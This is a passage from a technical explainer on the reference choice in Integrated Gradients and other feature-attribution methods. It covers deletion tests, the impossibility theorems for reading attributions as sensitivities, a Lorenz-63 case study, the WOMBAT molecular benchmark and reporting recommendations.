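
Each ranking outperforms the others when the test uses the reference from which that ranking was computed. This holds for every linear readout, because replacing cᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by exactly concept i's IG score from the reference r.

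Sarpong and Commey name this dependence as the main limitation of insertion and deletion curves.

Other tests have different biases. Infidelity, which they also review, changes the input by a random vector I and compares the change in output with I·φ, where φ is the list of scores. In a linear model with slopes w, the output changes by w·I, so using the slopes as scores gives a perfect result. In the example, (2, 1) does better than (6, 4) and (1, 3) because the test measures sensitivity.

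Retraining makes the replacement value matter less, because a network trained on the altered data can learn to ignore it. The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") overwrites the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new network and measures the loss of accuracy. But the new network may also rely on features that the original network ignored, so the result reflects the data more than the network we wanted to explain.

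Another check is to replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the attributions change. IG passes, and can do so with many different references, so this check doesn't help us choose among them.

Deletion tests remain useful for comparing methods that share a reference, as long as the test uses that reference too. They can then show which method handles saturation and interactions better, but not which reference to use.

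### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby changes

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attributions cannot reliably answer such questions.

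The reason is visible with one input. Completeness forces IG to equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope at x. Here are three functions with the input 2 and the reference 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

An attribution of 1 is compatible with an output that rises, stays level or falls as x increases. Functions that behave identically near the input can also have different attributions. Adding 4 × ReLU(1 − x) to the first function doesn't change the output near x = 2, but it raises the output at the reference to 4, so the attribution becomes −3.

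The theorem covers methods that are complete and "linear". Linear here means that in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. IG and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley value methods, have both properties. If a network responds to only one of its many inputs, the two properties make that input's attribution equal to the difference between the network's output and its output at the reference, as in the table.

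Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the reference lies at least partly outside the neighborhood that the user asks about. They also assume that the possible networks include functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which holds for ReLU networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, for every behavior near the input and every number φ, some network has both that behavior and the attribution φ.

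No rule for reading the attribution therefore beats guessing in the worst case. Suppose an analyst who sees the attribution φ answers "rising" with probability h. Some rising network and some falling network both have this attribution. The analyst is right about the first with probability h and about the second with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no more than 1/2, which a coin flip achieves for both networks.

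The paper also gives an average-case theorem for the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. According to the theorem, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these functions. This is correct for n = 2 and the reference −0.8. The slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a exceeds 5, so their signs differ about 31% of the time. The reference 0.8 also meets the theorem's stated condition, but the attribution is then positive when a exceeds 0.56, so the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The bound therefore needs a further condition, such as references that average zero.

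### The experiments and the alternative

To see whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, the researchers tested ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict whether increasing the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

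SHAP and IG performed near chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with zero, which was the mean for the tabular data.

A linear network would produce the same gap between references. If the reference is each feature's minimum, an attribution has the same sign as the slope, because no feature lies below its minimum. With the mean as the reference, the sign is reversed for every feature below average. The experiment predicted the direction by comparing each attribution with a threshold, without first dividing by the feature's difference from the reference, so some of IG's poor performance may come from this rule.

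Their alternative is to define the question precisely and query the network directly. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ, one can evaluate the network at n random values of that feature. If the network's slopes never exceed L and an effect counts when it reaches ε, this test raises no false alarms and detects an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and with ten features it takes about 20,000 to exceed 90%. Testing a single concept takes few evaluations because the activation only has to move along one direction. The analyst must still decide how far to move it and what to hold fixed.

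### How far the theorem reaches

One could reply that IG's attributions are correct for all three functions in the table. Each output is 1 higher at the input than at the reference, and IG guarantees only that its attributions add up to this difference. The theorem is an objection to reading attributions as sensitivities. Sarpong and Commey summarize it more broadly, as proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem doesn't imply that two methods must disagree when they are used to answer the same question.

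It also assumes that the user knows very little about the network. Suppose we know that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. The average slope on the IG path then differs from the slope at the input by at most

M × ‖c − c′‖ / 2

Dividing a concept's IG score by the distance covered in that coordinate therefore gives the slope along that coordinate at the input, up to this error. The closer the reference is to the input, the more one can learn from the attribution about nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting the slopes alone doesn't help. The three functions in the table have slopes between −1 and 1, but their gradients jump at the kinks.

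A plain gradient needs no reference, but it isn't a complete solution either. The same paper proves that it can detect whether a network is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighborhood of the input. How small depends on the network, since a function can be flat at the input and steep right next to it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, analyze gradients and SHAP in the same framework. They start with all the functions a user considers possible, keep those that match the prediction and the explanation, and ask whether the explanation narrows down what the network might predict on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradients and curvature are known to be low. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative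 for shallow ones. Whether or not the method has a reference, its informativeness here depends mostly on how much the user already knows about the network.

### A chaotic system with known equations

We can learn more from systems whose workings are known. The Lorenz-63 system has three variables, which change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Its states trace a butterfly shape with two wings, called the attractor. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead. The network's typical error was 0.67% after scaling.

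Gradient times input uses zero as its reference. In the original coordinates, zero is the origin, a resting point off the attractor. Standardizing the data first makes zero the mean state, which the researchers also used as the reference for IG. They warn that a mean may not be a state the system can reach.

Reversing the signs of x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so both should average zero over a long run. But if x and y are both zero, the first two equations keep them there while z shrinks toward zero. A system circling the wings never passes through such a state, because it could not leave it again. IG from the mean therefore compares each forecast with the forecast for a state that never occurs.

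To judge the attributions, the researchers calculated the true system's derivatives from its equations and put them into the formulas for the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG. This gave three physical standards that don't involve the network. Each type of method agreed best with its own standard. At 500 states, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 when the types matched, leaving out one variant, and at 0.19 to 0.33 when they didn't. The signs agreed in at least 90% of cases for matching types and in 65% to 76% for mismatched ones.

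These standards test whether the network has learned the right derivatives, but not whether the reference is right, because each standard uses the same reference as the method being tested. IG from the mean could match its standard perfectly even if no forecaster would be interested in a comparison with the mean.

Good forecasts also don't guarantee realistic explanations. On the wings, where small disturbances grow slowly, the network forecast best but its explanations were furthest from the physical standards. Many different slopes can produce a good forecast there. An attribution can therefore describe the network correctly without describing the physical system correctly.

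Higgs and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests suit physical systems. Changing one variable alone can create an impossible state, so they suggest changing groups of physically connected variables together. Some tests penalize explanations that change sharply after a small change to the input, but near a tipping point a sharp change may be correct.

### Molecular networks built by hand

A zero reference is much easier to defend in *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 networks with weights set by hand. Each network detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule and outputs 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it isn't. The networks made no errors when tested on millions of real molecules.

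Atoms pass messages to their neighbors, and each message is a product of terms for the sender, the receiver and the bond. If all of an atom's features are zero, it can't send or receive messages, just as if it weren't in the molecule. If every atom's features are zero, the output is 0. This reference therefore meets both criteria recommended in the 2017 paper on IG, which are that it has a near-zero output and represents a real absence.

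The correct explanation is also known, because only the atoms in the pattern should matter. Matuszek and colleagues measured how well each method ranked these atoms above the others, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They gave each network two alternative final steps, one that takes a maximum over atoms and one that levels off at 1.

| Method | Final step with a maximum | Final step that levels off |
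|---|---|---|
| IG from zero | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The gradient methods fail in the last column because of saturation. In the other column, the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy of the pattern, even if the molecule contains several.

IG still made mistakes from this well-justified reference. With the final step that levels off, it ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 networks, but for one of the others it failed in about 15% of molecules. That network has a unit that responds to a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbors. At a fraction α of the way from zero to the molecule, each message has the size α³, so the unit's activation is

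ReLU(4α³ − 3)

It stays off until α is about 0.91 and then climbs to 1. During the climb, all four carbons raise it equally, including any outside the pattern. IG gives the carbons outside the pattern credit, although deleting one altogether leaves the output at 1, because a separate circuit handles nitrogen atoms with three carbon neighbors. The error comes from the path, which runs through partly faded atoms that no real molecule contains.

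The researchers then deliberately made the problem worse. They rebuilt another of the networks with extra layers that repeatedly check whether each atom has a neighbor, which is true of every atom in a connected molecule. The predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but the share of molecules in which IG ranked the atoms perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%. So a good reference and correct predictions aren't enough to make IG reliable. The result is consistent with implementation invariance, since the two networks can differ on faded molecules.

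We can't learn from hand-built networks how often trained ones have these problems, and Matuszek and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to rank methods. The known answer also depends on an implicit reference, as it does in the synthetic benchmark for climate regression. An atom belongs to the explanation because the pattern would be incomplete without it. If the reference were a second molecule with the same pattern, the atoms in that pattern should score about zero.

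### What to report

Since no test can determine which reference to use, readers need to know which one was used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, based on a taxonomy that describes an attribution method by up to five choices. The last column of the next table shows how those choices apply to concepts.

| Choice | Question it answers | What to state for a concept attribution |
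|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | The value an absent concept takes, and what happens to the other concepts |
| Reference | Compared with what? | The reference in words, and the output there |
| Path | By what route? | Whether the input or the activation moves, along which line, and in how many steps |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changes count as local? | The size and kind of changes, including the replacement values in any test |
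| Conservation rule | What total does the method pass back through the network? | Whether it is a raw score or a probability, and how far the attributions are from adding up to it |

A report of concept attributions also needs to state the layer, how the analyst found each direction, and the contrast set. For the first zebra example, a short report could read: "Compared with the average picture, which has a raw zebra score of 3, picture A scores 2 points higher because of its stripes and 0.5 higher because it has fewer spots."

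Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the attribution as the only correct one. Similarly, they argue that before concluding that two methods disagree about a network, one should check that both explain the same output, use the same features and reference, and have small numerical errors.

### Stability across references

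A researcher can also repeat the analysis with several plausible references. If a conclusion holds with each of them, it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. The test of Visual-TCAV with zero, mean and noise references provides this kind of support.

Agreement between methods offers similar reassurance, with similar limits. Šarčević and Frid (*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, 2026) applied five methods to networks that detect depression from the brain recordings of 140 people. The methods partly agreed on which regions mattered, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory and don't claim to have found markers of depression.

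An attribution can keep the same sign across several references and still mislead. For the function min(x, 3 − x) at x = 2, the references −1, 0 and 0.5 give attributions of 2, 1 and 0.5. All three are positive, but increasing x from 2 lowers the output.

In a linear model, changing the reference flips an attribution's sign only if the input lies between the two references. One can predict this from the concept coordinates without running the network, so the sign's stability provides no information about the network.
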